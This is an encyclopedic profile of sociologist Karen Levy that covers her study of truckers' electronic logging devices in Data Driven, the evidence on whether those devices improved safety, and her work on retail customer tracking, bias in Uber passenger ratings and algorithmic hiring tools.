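# Karen Levy, sociologist and lawyer of workplace surveillance

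## Training, posts and honours

Karen Levy is a sociologist and lawyer in Cornell University's Department of Information Science. She studies what happens to people, especially at work, when governments, employers and other institutions use digital technology to enforce rules and make decisions. Her best-known work is *Data Driven* (2022), a book about American long-haul truck drivers and the electronic monitors that federal regulators required in their cabs. She has also written about customer tracking in shops, hiring software, monitoring between partners and relatives, automation and artificial intelligence.

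Most of this work concerns what changes when an institution uses technology instead of people to enforce its rules. People usually have some discretion. A police officer can wave on a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, while an automatic camera issues the ticket every time. Levy discussed this most directly in *Cyborg Trucking*, a 2022 interview with Phenomenal World. She said that technology can enforce a rule by making it harder to break or by watching for the people who break it, and that institutions adopt it because they expect it to be cheaper or more consistent. In her view, they find out only afterwards that people often had good reasons for applying the rule unevenly.

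Loose enforcement also has problems, since discretion lets officials play favourites and a rule that everyone evades may protect nobody. Levy seems aware of this. When Fleischman (2022), in *Monitoring invades truckers' privacy without boosting safety*, asked Levy whether her view of the truckers' monitors had changed as she wrote the book, Levy replied that going back to the old way was not necessarily the answer, because it had been "pretty terrible economically for workers." She prefers to treat a troublesome technology as a clue to some larger social or economic problem.

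### From law to sociology

Levy earned her law degree at Indiana University's Maurer School of Law and her doctorate in sociology at Princeton University. She also worked as a law clerk in the federal courts, according to the biography in *Mullins Prize 2015*, from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S). A clerk researches points of law for a judge and helps to draft opinions. Many American lawyers go into practice after a clerkship, but Levy did not.

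In Mechanical Dolphin's *Scripturient Interview* (2023), Levy said she guessed she had been a rule follower as a child, and only later began to wonder what rules were and whether people meant them. She already had that interest when she went to law school, and had no great wish to be a lawyer. Nobody hires a lawyer "to wax poetic about what rules are," she said; employers expect lawyers to work with rules. She went on to a PhD because she had "much more interest in the sociology of the system than working within the ..."

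A practising lawyer needs to know what a rule requires and whether it covers the client, but Levy wanted to know how rules affect the people who live under them, including how they shift power from one group to another. She told Mechanical Dolphin that a rule's wording may not show its real effect. She sees a parallel in digital platforms, where a researcher also has to look closely at how people use them to understand how they work.

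She gave the example of acoustic separation, an idea from legal theory in which a legal system may give the public one message and its judges another. The public message might be a flat prohibition on killing, while the instructions to courts allow some leniency towards a person who killed under duress. Both messages have a purpose, but the system works only if neither audience listens too closely to the other's. Levy also mentioned the paradox that people often find it unfair when an official follows a rule to the letter. Software that applies the written rule in every case makes arrangements like these harder to maintain and forces people to ask whether those who wrote the rule meant it. In 2023 she said her next project would take up that question through the idea of loopholes.

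### The 2011 radio report

By 2011 Levy was a graduate student looking for a setting in which to study how enforcement was moving from people to digital devices. She had begun to think about traffic, since ordinary people often encounter both rules and technology on the road. Then she heard a radio report about truckers who were upset at a proposed federal rule that would require monitors in their cabs to track their working hours.

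She went to a truck stop to see what talking to drivers would be like. In New America's *In it for the Long Haul* (2022) she said she went that same afternoon; a year later she told Mechanical Dolphin that she could not quite remember whether it was that day, but it was certainly that week. Her accounts agree that she was interested in enforcement before she was interested in truckers, which helps explain why her book about trucking has found so many readers with no interest in trucks. She found the drivers easy to talk to, and the visit gave her a subject for her dissertation.

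The proposed rule concerned the federal hours-of-service rules, which limit how long commercial truck drivers may drive and work before resting, so that exhausted people don't drive heavy vehicles. Interstate truckers have worked under such limits since the 1930s, and for most of that time they recorded their own hours in paper logbooks. *‘Data Driven’ Review*, an account on Marc Levinson's website of Levy's book, describes how truckers, their employers and their customers all predictably got around the rules when the limits got in the way of making money.

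On 1 February 2011 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that regulates trucking, published its proposal to replace the logbooks. The proposal, *Electronic On-Board Recorders and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2011), used an earlier name for the monitors. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Proposes EOBR Mandate for All Interstate Drivers* (2011), the rule would apply to every carrier that had to keep logbooks, about 500,000 in all, but not to short-haul carriers that used timecards.

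The industry split over the mandate. The American Trucking Associations had come to support one in general terms, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who run their own trucks, still opposed it. Large carriers said compulsory devices would make competition fairer, but the independents believed the real aim was to load them with costs. National Public Radio's *Morning Edition* covered the dispute during the agency's public comment period. In *EOBRs controversy over the national airwaves missing extant/emerging solutions*, the trade magazine Overdrive complained that the broadcast had left out cheaper devices already on sale or on the way. Levy's interviewer described the report she heard as an NPR story, and it may or may not have been this one.

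In 2012, Congress ordered long-distance truckers to record their hours electronically. A revised proposal in March 2014 introduced the lasting name "electronic logging device" (ELD) for a device wired to a truck's engine that records driving time. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Proposes Use of Electronic Logbooks to Improve Efficiency, Safety* (2014) promised better compliance and less paperwork. Hours-of-service records were the largest paperwork burden in the federal government after tax filings. Officials estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. Most US long-haul trucks have had to carry an ELD since December 2017, and the mandate took full effect in 2019.

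The ELD law left truckers' mandatory breaks and daily and weekly limits on hours unchanged, as the review on Levinson's website notes, but an engine sensor now recorded the driving that drivers had previously logged by hand. This mattered for Levy's work because a researcher could study a change in enforcement without a change in the rules complicating the comparison. In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy described the aim of the monitoring as automating truckers' compliance, which is almost exactly the question she had pursued in graduate school.

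She studied it mainly through ethnography, spending long periods watching and interviewing the people concerned. The method suits a question about discretion, because the statute and the product manual do not record how people bend a rule or why others let them. It is much less suited to measuring whether a rule saves lives. Levy has said plainly that she drew on other researchers' quantitative work for crash numbers and safety effects and did none of her own.

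### New York

After Princeton, Levy went to New York University as a postdoctoral associate. By 2015 she was dividing her time there between the law school's Information Law Institute and the Department of Media, Culture, and Communication. She was also a fellow of the Data & Society Research Institute, an independent organisation that studies the social effects of data and automation.

Levy's work from this period, as listed in Data & Society's *Karen Levy*, took the question well beyond trucks. In March 2016 she and Dave Johns published a commentary on open data in science and government, arguing that bills written in the language of data transparency can sometimes serve as Trojan horses for other ends. The argument seems to reflect her legal training, since it judges bills by their effects rather than their stated aims. Her work that year also included an interview on surveillance in intimate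 relationships and a piece with Solon Barocas, then a Data & Society affiliate, on what shops' customer data could mean for their staff. With Barocas, Alex Rosenblat and Tim Hwang, she examined how passengers' ratings might carry bias into the evaluation of Uber drivers. She also worked with Mary Madden, Michele Gilman and Alice Marwick on the particular harm that privacy violations do to poor Americans.

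Most of these were joint projects that crossed fields. The organisation called her a fellow in summer 2016 and an affiliate by March 2017, but the collaborations continued.

### Cornell and the later fellowships

Levy's long-term post is at Cornell, where she is an associate professor in the Department of Information Science, part of the Ann S. Bowers College of Computing and Information Science. Cornell's news service described her as an associate professor in December 2022, so she had been promoted from assistant professor by then. Older biographies still call her an assistant professor, including *Karen Levy*, on the site of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), and New America's page about her fellowship. Mechanical Dolphin also used the lower title in February 2023.

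She is also an associate member of the Cornell Law School faculty and teaches there. Her two affiliations give her two academic audiences, and she also addresses truckers through the trucking press and radio. She told Mechanical Dolphin that she can spend the first twenty minutes of a talk to sociologists or legal scholars explaining how trucking works. Truckers already know this, so she had to work out what she could offer them. She said she and her students discuss in class how stories and statistics can work together, since one policymaker may be persuaded by a number and another by an account of somebody's early shift.

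New America, a think tank in Washington, made Levy a fellow in 2019 through its National Fellows Program, which is for writers and researchers working on large projects. Her title was New Arizona Fellow, and she spent the year writing *Data Driven*. The fellowship also fitted her view that she has a personal responsibility to get research to people who might be able to change things. She does not think universities necessarily reward that effort.

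Her other fellowship is with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-running groups of scholars from different countries and disciplines. She held it by June 2023 and belongs to the group described in CIFAR's *Innovation, Equity & The Future of Prosperity*. Its members are looking for kinds of innovation that reduce inequality in rich countries, particularly in artificial intelligence, care and housing. Her colleagues there include the legal scholar Yochai Benkler of Harvard, the sociologist Adia Harvey Wingfield of Washington University in St Louis and the roboticist Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto. Regular contact with an engineer who builds robots is probably useful to Levy, who studies technology mostly from the side of the people subject to it.

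### Honours

Levy won early recognition for her trucking research. In 2015 4S gave her its Nicholas C. Mullins Award for *The Contexts of Control* (2015), an article in the journal *The Information Society*. The article examines fleet management systems, the software trucking firms use to collect detailed data on drivers' locations and behaviour. The systems send this data to a distant dispatcher, who can then know in real time much of what only the driver used to know. The award committee singled out her account of how firms strip the data of the circumstances on the road that produced it, then use it in new social settings where it helps them control the driver. The committee also praised her fieldwork and said that scholars of science and technology had largely neglected the setting. In accepting the award, Levy thanked her funders (the National Science Foundation, Princeton, Intel Labs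 and the Horowitz Foundation for Social Policy) and the truckers who had given her their time.

Cornell gave Levy its Ann S. Bowers award for excellence in research in 2022, according to CIFAR's *Karen Levy*. Princeton University Press published her book *Data Driven* the same year, and it won three prizes, each from a different academic field.

The McGannon Center at Fordham University gave its 2022 book award to Levy's *Data Driven* (2023). The award goes to the most notable book on the social justice, policy or ethical side of communication technology, and comes with $2,000 and an invitation to speak at Fordham. The Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) named *Data Driven* the best information science book of 2023, an award for the most outstanding contribution to the field among books of the preceding calendar year. In ASIS&T's announcement, Levy said that the effects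 of surveillance and automation on low-wage workers were "critically important policy issues."

In 2023 Levy also won the Book Award of the American Sociological Association's section on communication, information technologies and media sociology (CITAMS). The section's award page lists two honourable mentions for that year: Diane Vaughan's *Dead Reckoning*, on air traffic control, and Francesca Tripodi's *The Propagandists' Playbook*.

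## The study of truck drivers

Levy's research for *Data Driven* ran from around 2011 until after the 2017 mandate, so she could observe the industry before and after it. She limited her fieldwork to the United States, partly because she lives there and partly because the story depends on how American trucking and its regulation developed.

### Fieldwork

The first truck stop Levy visited was in Portland, Oregon, and she conducted many of her early interviews in truck-stop bars. She told Mechanical Dolphin that she did not want drivers to lose income by talking to her, and those in the bar were already on a break. She befriended a bartender, one of the only other women there, who knew the regulars and suggested people to interview. She also kept a dictionary of CB radio slang, because at first she had to keep interrupting drivers to ask what they meant. According to Fleischman, she interviewed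 dozens of truckers and other industry people.

The publisher's description of the book also mentions trade shows and law offices. Levy sat in on regulatory meetings where people argued over technical standards for the devices, and she read many product manuals, which she didn't enjoy but found revealing. Some of those standards no longer matter, but the arguments showed her what each group wanted from the machines. She also went on trucking radio, where listeners told her about new cases. One caller with sleep apnoea said his company received the data from his breathing machine and rang him if he slept less than seven hours.

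Levy has discussed how her own position affected the work. She was a fairly young white woman from Princeton, and truckers were happy to explain things to her, but she was also asked to have a chaperone when visiting a loading yard. She was pregnant for part of the fieldwork, which got in the way at times and led her to other informants. Although she comes from Indiana and knew people like truck drivers, she at first took their cowboy manner mostly as fun. One driver told her that the work is frightening, that people do it to pay the bills at home, and that the swagger helps them face it.

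Levy finds exaggeration and rumour useful because a tall tale shows how a driver wants an outsider to see him. She does not claim that her interviews measure how often drivers cheat a device.

Companies that sold the devices were keen to learn from her how drivers got round them. She refused to tell them because she did not think it would be a legitimate or respectful use of what her informants had told her. Her book does describe several of the methods.

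### Why drivers work tired

Levy begins her argument with the deregulation of trucking around 1980, when Congress let almost anyone enter the business and ended federal control of freight rates. Firms then competed by cutting labour costs. She told Phenomenal World that a driver's annual pay fell from $110,000 in 1980 to $47,000 in 2022, and that union membership fell from about 60 per cent of the industry in the early 1970s to 25 per cent in the 1990s. She relies here on Michael Belzer, an economist and former trucker.

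Most long-haul firms pay by the mile, so drivers earn nothing while inspecting the truck, sitting in traffic or waiting at a warehouse to load or unload. Shippers have little reason to shorten the warehouse waits, known as detention time, because the waits cost them nothing. Truckers are also exempt from the overtime provisions of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law that entitles most American workers to extra pay for long weeks. A driver who needs more money has to drive more miles, even when tired.

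With a paper logbook, a driver who had lost an afternoon at a loading dock could drive into the night and still record a legal day. The electronic logging device (ELD) makes that much harder, but it doesn't change how drivers are paid. In Levy's view, truckers broke the hours rules because the way the industry was set up forced them to, and recording their hours more accurately treats only a symptom.

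Under the rules, drivers lose income when they have to wait. A driver may drive for up to 11 hours, but only within 14 consecutive hours of starting work, and time spent waiting counts toward the 14-hour limit. Teachout (2022), a law professor who reviewed the book for *The American Prospect*, gave the example of a driver who starts at 7 a.m. and so cannot legally drive after 9 p.m.

Suppose, using invented figures, that this driver earns 60 cents a mile and averages 55 miles an hour. Inspections, meals and normal loading take three hours, which leaves 11 for driving, so the driver covers 605 miles and earns $363. If a warehouse holds the truck for four extra hours, only seven hours of legal driving remain, enough for 385 miles and $231, although the working day is just as long. With a paper log, the driver could carry on until 1 a.m., finish the 605 miles and write down a later start. With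 an ELD, the driver can earn more only by speeding up, and would recover $42 by averaging 65 miles an hour.

Drivers can still report false hours with the device because it records time only when the truck is moving. A driver can log waiting time as off-duty and save hours against the weekly limit. The National Academies' review *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) cites Levy on this point.

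Four extra hours of waiting in a day is unusual. One estimate in the same review is that drivers are delayed at about one stop in ten, for an average of 1.4 hours. Teachout puts the earnings that drivers lose to waiting at up to $1.3 billion a year, or roughly $650 each if spread evenly over the two million long-haul drivers she counts. Detention therefore probably explains only part of the overwork, and the low rate per mile has to explain much of the rest.

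Research on pay mostly supports Levy's argument but doesn't settle the matter. The National Academies committee described a large firm, J.B. Hunt, that raised pay for eligible drivers by an average of 39 per cent in the 1990s. Researchers linked the raise to about half as many crashes. But the firm had also changed its hiring, and the better pay attracted more experienced drivers, so the effect of pay alone is unclear. No one has randomly assigned truckers to different kinds of pay. The committee also found no driver-level evidence that ties detention directly to fatigue, although one study that filmed drivers at work found more dangerous incidents as total working time rose, including time spent on tasks other than driving.

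Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes a newer analysis of more than 40,000 carriers, co-written by Belzer. Higher pay was associated with fewer crashes, but the link weakened when jobs were scarce or carriers' costs rose. Pay reform might therefore improve safety less in a downturn, when drivers have the least power to refuse a bad load.

### Dispatchers, data buyers and inspectors

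The federal rule requires only that an electronic logging device store working-time data for inspectors to retrieve. Levy compares it to a law requiring everyone to carry a phone that can make calls. Almost nobody sells a phone that does only that, so in practice people would have to carry a smartphone, with its camera and location tracking. Trucking firms had to buy the hardware anyway, and adding software to track speed, braking and fuel use cost them little more. Levy calls the mandate a scaffold for this wider surveillance.

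Some firms had tracked trucks by satellite since at least the early 1990s, and the mandate spread the equipment to firms that had done without it. Large carriers opposed the rule at first but, Levy says, came to support it once they saw what they could do with the data. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, she describes scorecards that rank drivers against their co-workers, and insurers and parking companies that want the same information. Some truckers pay $15 of their own money to reserve a parking space. One product she describes searches hours-of-service records for signs that a driver is about to quit.

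Dispatchers gained the most immediate power. A driver used to decide alone whether a storm was too bad to drive through. Now a dispatcher hundreds of miles away can see that the truck has stopped, check a weather channel and order the driver back on the road. Citing the book, Teachout reports that almost a third of drivers in one survey said a dispatcher had woken them to drive, and two-thirds said they had orders to drive longer. Such pressure is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to prevent fatigue.

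Levy told Phenomenal World she was surprised by how far employers tolerate or even encourage rule-breaking when freight is late. *Panopticons of the Interstate*, a working trucker's review essay in American Affairs, lists some ways around the rules: editing the log afterwards, recording a trip as personal use of the truck, or driving very slowly around a customer's yard. Drivers have also tampered with the hardware. Some put a sticker on the cab saying it has an ELD when it does not, hoping an inspector will not check.

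Levy's book examines why officers often did not want to inspect electronic logging devices (ELDs). An officer could take a paper logbook through the window and check it against fuel receipts outside the cab while the driver waited. To inspect an ELD, the officer has to climb into the cab, and because there are many models, some officers need the driver's help to work them. Encounters that used to be adversarial became awkwardly cooperative as both tried to figure out a confusing machine. ELDs were meant to tighten enforcement, but according to *‘Data Driven’ Review*, they led to fewer and less effective roadside inspections.

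Levy does see one benefit for drivers. They could use the records to see which shippers and receivers keep trucks waiting longest, then refuse those loads or bargain over them. The trucker in American Affairs is less hopeful because regulators and large fleets had promised that the data would reduce delays, but in his experience the delays got worse.

### Did the devices make roads safer?

The Department of Transportation expected the mandate to save 26 lives and prevent 562 injuries a year. Nearly 5,000 people died in large-truck crashes in 2017, so 26 lives is about half of one per cent of that total. Ordinary variation from year to year would hide an effect that small, so national totals cannot confirm it or rule it out. Testing it requires a comparison group.

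Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used the fact that many of the largest carriers had installed ELDs years before they had to. They compared a control group of eight of these firms with smaller carriers, most of which waited for the mandate. They reasoned that a change in freight traffic or weather would affect both groups, while the mandate would mainly affect the small carriers. Their data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

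After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours-of-service violations but 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms and may have risen. Drivers with limited legal hours and bills to pay have an obvious reason to speed. Scott and colleagues explain the pattern through offence displacement, an idea from criminology that people who can no longer commit one offence turn to another.

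The study is limited by its data, which end less than nine months after the mandate began and only five months after strict enforcement started in April 2018. Andrew Balthrop, one of the researchers, was careful to say only that the mandate "did not immediately achieve its goal" in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. Citations also depend on what officers look for, and an inspector who finds fewer faults in the logs may write more tickets for speeding. Later accounts have been less cautious. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reported in 2026 that monitored truckers were more likely to crash, a stronger claim than the researchers made.

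An industry analyst disputed the finding on speed but not the crash results. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he compared the eight months before and after April 2018 and found that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. The two findings on speed could both be correct, since he looked at all carriers together and had no control group. He thinks drivers slowed down because employers could now see their speed. That explanation is awkward for Levy because it would mean the mandate reduced speeding through the extra surveillance she criticises.

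Elking (2022) used a similar before-and-after comparison between groups and found that the mandate had not reduced road deaths. The regulator, the FMCSA, has not claimed that it did. *ELDs increased compliance, but what about safety?* (2023), an article in Land Line, the magazine of the independent drivers' association that fought the mandate, quotes the agency's report to Congress. The share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19 per cent in December 2017 to 0.77 per cent in December 2021. The agency said that the pandemic, changes to the hours rules in 2020 and a new drug-testing database made it hard to isolate the devices' effect on safety.

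Levy went further and told Fleischman that crash rates rose after the devices became mandatory. The longest consistent data series on deaths is in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

| Year | Deaths in large-truck crashes | Car and other passenger-vehicle occupants killed per 100 million truck miles | Truck occupants killed per 100 million truck miles |
|---|---|---|---|
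| 2009 | 3,380 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 2014 | 3,908 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 4,906 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| 2019 | 5,032 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | 5,969 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| 2024 | 5,340 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Deaths had been climbing for years before the mandate. Deaths per mile driven were level between 2017 and 2019, rose during the pandemic years, and by 2024 were slightly below their 2017 level. These figures cover deaths rather than all crashes, so they do not directly contradict Levy, but someone writing in 2022 was looking at the years with the highest rates.

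A rise in crashes after the mandate can show that safety did not improve much, but not that the devices caused the rise. The totals include trucks that never needed an ELD, and they vary with traffic and the behaviour of other motorists. In a 2006 federal study, investigators traced 56 per cent of crashes between trucks and passenger vehicles mainly to the passenger vehicle's driver. Heavy Duty Trucking noted that in a 2019 version of the research by Scott and colleagues, accidents increased at large carriers, most of which already used electronic logs. Something other than the mandate must have contributed to that increase.

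Levy also suggests that the monitoring causes harm because experienced drivers resent it and quit, leaving the road to novices. New drivers do crash more often, so this would matter if many veterans left, but nobody has a good count of how many did. A 2018 resolution in the House of Representatives called for a study of how many drivers had stopped driving because of the mandate, but it died in committee. The evidence supports Levy's claim that nobody has shown a safety benefit. Her suggestion that the devices made roads more dangerous is plausible for small carriers but unproven for the industry as a whole.

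### The rules in 2026

The mandate remains in force, and some cheating is now done through the devices themselves. Lockridge (2026) reports in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* that on 12 November 2026 the FMCSA took 133 ELDs off its approved register, its largest removal to date. The agency revoked 121 and the makers withdrew 12. It alleged that some providers let carriers ring a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road. It said others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections, or produced records of trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour to make a long drive look short.

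Manufacturers still certify their own products. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, planned to call for independent certification instead. The frauds are what one would expect from Levy's argument, since the incentive to drive illegal hours remained after paper logbooks were replaced, and a market developed to serve it. They also cast some doubt on the compliance figures, because a well-forged record looks the same as a record of a legal day.

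The FMCSA is also preparing to test looser limits on drivers' hours. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials due in 2027, one of which would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock. A driver held up at a warehouse could then recover some of the lost driving time. The wait would still be unpaid, and the driver would finish later at night.

### Reviews and Levy's answer

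Teachout called the book "exceptional" and especially liked that Levy built her account by listening to drivers and watching them rather than working like an economist. However, she wrote that surveillance doesn't work very well as a safety tool, a much firmer conclusion than the crash data support.

A reviewer for the British magazine Prospect had almost the opposite impression of the research. The reviewer found the book breezily written and its argument persuasive, but called it "library-bound, rather than roadside" and noted that the appendices, notes and index fill a third of its pages. The criticism seems harsh given the years Levy spent in truck stops, though it may be fair about how much of her fieldwork appears in the book.

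Marc Levinson, a historian of shipping who reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, praised it as concise and lively but thought its economics incomplete. He argued that heavy trucks do far more damage to highways than their fuel taxes pay for, and that this subsidy makes trucking artificially cheap and increases the amount of driving. He also asked why taxpayers should fund the extra truck parking that Levy wants. His objection is a good one against public parking, but it weakens her main argument less, because drivers paid by the mile would have the same reason to work tired in a smaller industry.

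The trucker in American Affairs agreed with nearly everything Levy says about surveillance but objected to parts of her portrait of drivers. Levy uses "self-exploitation" to describe how drivers who evade the monitors often end up working harder for the same employers. He thought she attributed this too much to money, since drivers sometimes break the rules to get home to their families or on principle. He also doubted that masculinity is still central to trucking, since the independence that once went with it has largely gone.

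His remedy was to loosen the technology's control. Levy has not gone that far, since she does not think scrapping the device would fix the job. She writes that it "might well be one component of a healthy, reorganized trucking industry." She wants drivers to be paid for all the hours they work and the overtime exemption to end. In 2023 she told Mechanical Dolphin that Congress was considering bills on overtime and guaranteed access to bathrooms, and that meaningful reform was still some way off but closer than at any time since she began her research.

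## Customer data, hiring software and surveillance between partners

Truck monitors collect data about drivers and give firms more control over those same drivers. Levy has also studied organisations that collect data about one group and use it to control another. Her main collaborator on this work is Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft Research and Cornell who studies how software can discriminate even when nobody intends it to. Together they have written about shops, Uber's passenger ratings and hiring software, and in 2025 about algorithmic delegates, which are AI systems that make some decisions on people's behalf. Levy wrote her main papers on surveillance between partners and relatives with other colleagues.

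### Tracking shoppers to manage staff

In *Refractive Surveillance*, Levy and Barocas (2018) used the term "refractive surveillance" for collecting data about one group in a way that gives control over another. They argued that most accounts of surveillance miss this common arrangement because they assume that the person being watched is the one who loses power. Shops, for example, track their customers partly to catch up with online retailers, which can easily record what each visitor looks at. Managers can then use the customer data to supervise their staff.

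Scheduling is the clearest case. In an invented example, an assistant in a clothes shop works from 10 to 6 for $15 an hour and earns $120. The manager plans shifts from total sales. Then the shop installs sensors that detect customers' phones, which also count people who leave without buying anything. Scheduling software uses the counts to forecast demand in 15-minute blocks and predicts crowds from 11 to 2 and from 5 to 7. It suggests a split shift covering only those five hours, and the manager accepts. The assistant now earns $75 and has an unpaid three-hour gap in the afternoon, too short for another job.

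Shop assistants now bear the cost of a quiet afternoon, which the shop used to bear. Some employers went further and used on-call shifts, which required workers to keep a day free without promising them work. In a 2015 study that Levy and Barocas cite, about 30 per cent of service workers said their employer used on-call shifts, and about half of those said they rarely ended up working one.

Customer tracking also changes how managers judge staff. To count shoppers accurately, the systems had to tell them apart from employees, so vendors gave employees Bluetooth badges or registered their phones. Once the systems could identify employees, vendors began selling reports on their work, with measures such as how long an assistant spent with a shopper and whether the shopper then bought something. Some vendors claim their products can read customers' emotions from video, which would let a manager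 assess a conversation that produced no sale.

In more expensive shops, sales assistants' knowledge of regular customers gives them bargaining power. At Chico's, an American women's clothing chain, assistants kept paper books about their clients' tastes and purchases. The company built an app that combined those notes with its own customer records and made them available to everyone. It was also developing a way to pass a departing assistant's client list to a colleague. This weakens an assistant's position when she asks for a raise, because the company can keep her clients' details if she leaves.

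Finally, stores can use the data to replace some staff altogether. Levy and Barocas discuss Amazon Go, a convenience store Amazon had just announced, where cameras and sensors would record what each customer took from the shelves and Amazon would charge for it automatically. The only employees in the promotional video are stocking shelves or preparing food.

Levy and Barocas drew mostly on the trade press and on material from vendors, who have an incentive to exaggerate. They did not measure how many shops used these systems or how well the systems worked. Their paper therefore explains how customer data could make retail jobs worse, but it can't show how often that has happened. They also describe how staff might benefit, since the same software could produce steadier hours and better information might help an assistant on commission sell more. Starbucks changed some of its scheduling after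 critical coverage in the *New York Times*, so the outcome depends partly on outside pressure.

The concept is very broad. Levy and Barocas suggest that it may apply whenever the evaluation of one person depends on the behaviour of another, which would include judging teachers by their pupils' exam results. It is most useful as a criticism of privacy rules that rely on consent. A shopper who accepts tracking in return for a discount has little reason to think about how it could affect a shop assistant's hours, and the assistant is not asked for consent.

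### Uber passengers as supervisors

The shoppers in that research only have to walk around the shop, but in other cases consumers do the supervising themselves. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Surveillant Consumer* (2018) introduces a paper in which Levy and Luke Stark describe consumers who use products to watch over their families and others whom companies enlist to manage workers.

*Discriminating Tastes* (2016), which Levy wrote with Alex Rosenblat, Barocas and a fourth author, examined Uber's rating system using Rosenblat's interviews with drivers and her research in their online forums. Passengers rated each trip from one to five stars, and Uber usually averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips. Drivers had to stay above roughly 4.6, depending on the city and service, or risk suspension or dismissal. Ratings could also decide whether a driver received a guaranteed hourly rate. Many passengers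 did not know about these consequences and thought four stars was a good rating.

With such a high threshold, a few prejudiced passengers can matter a great deal. Suppose a driver would average 4.7 from fair-minded passengers, but one passenger in 20 takes off three stars because of the driver's race. The average falls by 0.15 to 4.55, and the driver is now at risk of losing the work even though nobody at Uber has considered race.

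The researchers had no data on drivers' ratings by race, so they could not show that this was happening. They inferred from studies of similar settings that it was likely. On Craigslist, sellers received fewer and lower offers for an iPod when the photograph showed it in a black hand. Airbnb hosts were about 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names. Other studies had found racial bias in managers' ratings of employees. These findings are good reasons to suspect bias at Uber, but they don't show how large it would be, and rating a driver after a trip differs from deciding whether to accept a guest.

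An employer could not lawfully act on such prejudice directly, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hiring or firing according to customers' racial preferences, as the labour law blog OnLabor explains. The law also allows disparate impact claims, in which a worker challenges a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The worker does not have to prove intent to discriminate. Rosenblat and her co-authors thought that even this kind of claim would probably fail against Uber.

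One obstacle was that Title VII covers employees, while Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors. If a court decided that they were employees, Uber could still argue that ratings measure the quality of the service and that it had no other affordable way to supervise more than a million drivers. The drivers would also need data that only Uber held. Even with that data, they would have trouble proving that a particular rating was wrong, because a rating is supposed to record the passenger's opinion.

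Zatz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that laws other than employment law also regulate work. Contractor status may therefore be less of a barrier than it seems. Rosenblat and colleagues themselves noted that some state laws might protect contractors from discrimination.

Their first proposal is that Uber check whether the problem exists by comparing ratings and dismissals across groups of drivers, and publish the results. Uber could also require passengers to give a reason for a low rating, or discount the ratings of passengers who consistently mark minority drivers down. It could check complaints against data from drivers' phones, so that an accusation of speeding would count only if the phone recorded speeding. The researchers acknowledged that this would mean more surveillance of drivers, which is in tension with Levy's concerns about surveillance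 in trucking.

Another proposal was to raise the scores of drivers from protected groups. That looks legally risky if drivers are employees, because Congress banned race-based adjustments to employment test scores in 1991. The simplest remedy may be for Uber to stop dismissing drivers over their ratings and instead have trained staff investigate those with low scores. Uber would then have to pay for supervision that passengers now provide free. The paper also suggested that Congress and the courts extend discrimination law to platform workers and make it easier for workers who sue to reach the stage where they can see the company's data.

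### Hiring software

Employers also use data about their existing staff to decide which applicants to interview. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019, final version 2020), Raghavan, Barocas, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and Levy surveyed companies that sold software for this purpose.

The team began with 300 well-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a business database, and added 22 companies from two industry reports. They removed those without English-language websites and those that did not assess applicants at the screening stage, which left 45. They then removed 22 that did not clearly use predictive technology or did not offer an explicit assessment, and five that gave too little information to classify, which left 18 vendors. In April 2019 the researchers read everything on the vendors' websites, including reports and recorded webinars.

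Eleven vendors used questions, six analysed video interviews and six used games. Eight built their tests from data about a client's current and past employees, which tends to favour applicants who resemble the people already there. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or unequal effects in their own products. Thirteen gave no information about validation, which means checking whether a test predicts performance at work. The researchers looked only at public claims, so some vendors may have validated their tests privately.

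The vendors that made specific promises about fairness concentrated on the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb, a selection method may be discriminatory if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose 100 of 200 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants pass a test. The pass rates are 50 and 35 per cent, a ratio of 0.70. This is below 0.80, so the employer may have to defend the test. If 40 Black applicants had passed, the test would have met the rule.

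An employer can defend a test that fails the rule by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally useful method with a smaller disparity. Software makes such alternatives much easier to find. The vendors HireVue and pymetrics tested a model for unequal pass rates, then removed or reduced the weight of information closely correlated with race or sex. They used applicants' group membership while building the model but not when scoring individuals, which helped them avoid the ban on adjusting scores by race.

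Meeting the four-fifths rule is better than ignoring unequal results, and Levy and her co-authors accepted that many vendors were trying to improve on biased human interviewers. But they worried that the rule tests too little. Federal guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if it has a disparate impact, so an employer whose test meets the rule may not have to show that it works. Choosing applicants by tossing a coin would satisfy the rule in the long run. A test could also pass equal shares of two groups while picking the best candidates from one and choosing almost at random from the other. They therefore wanted vendors to check whether their tests were equally accurate for each group and to publish much more about their methods.

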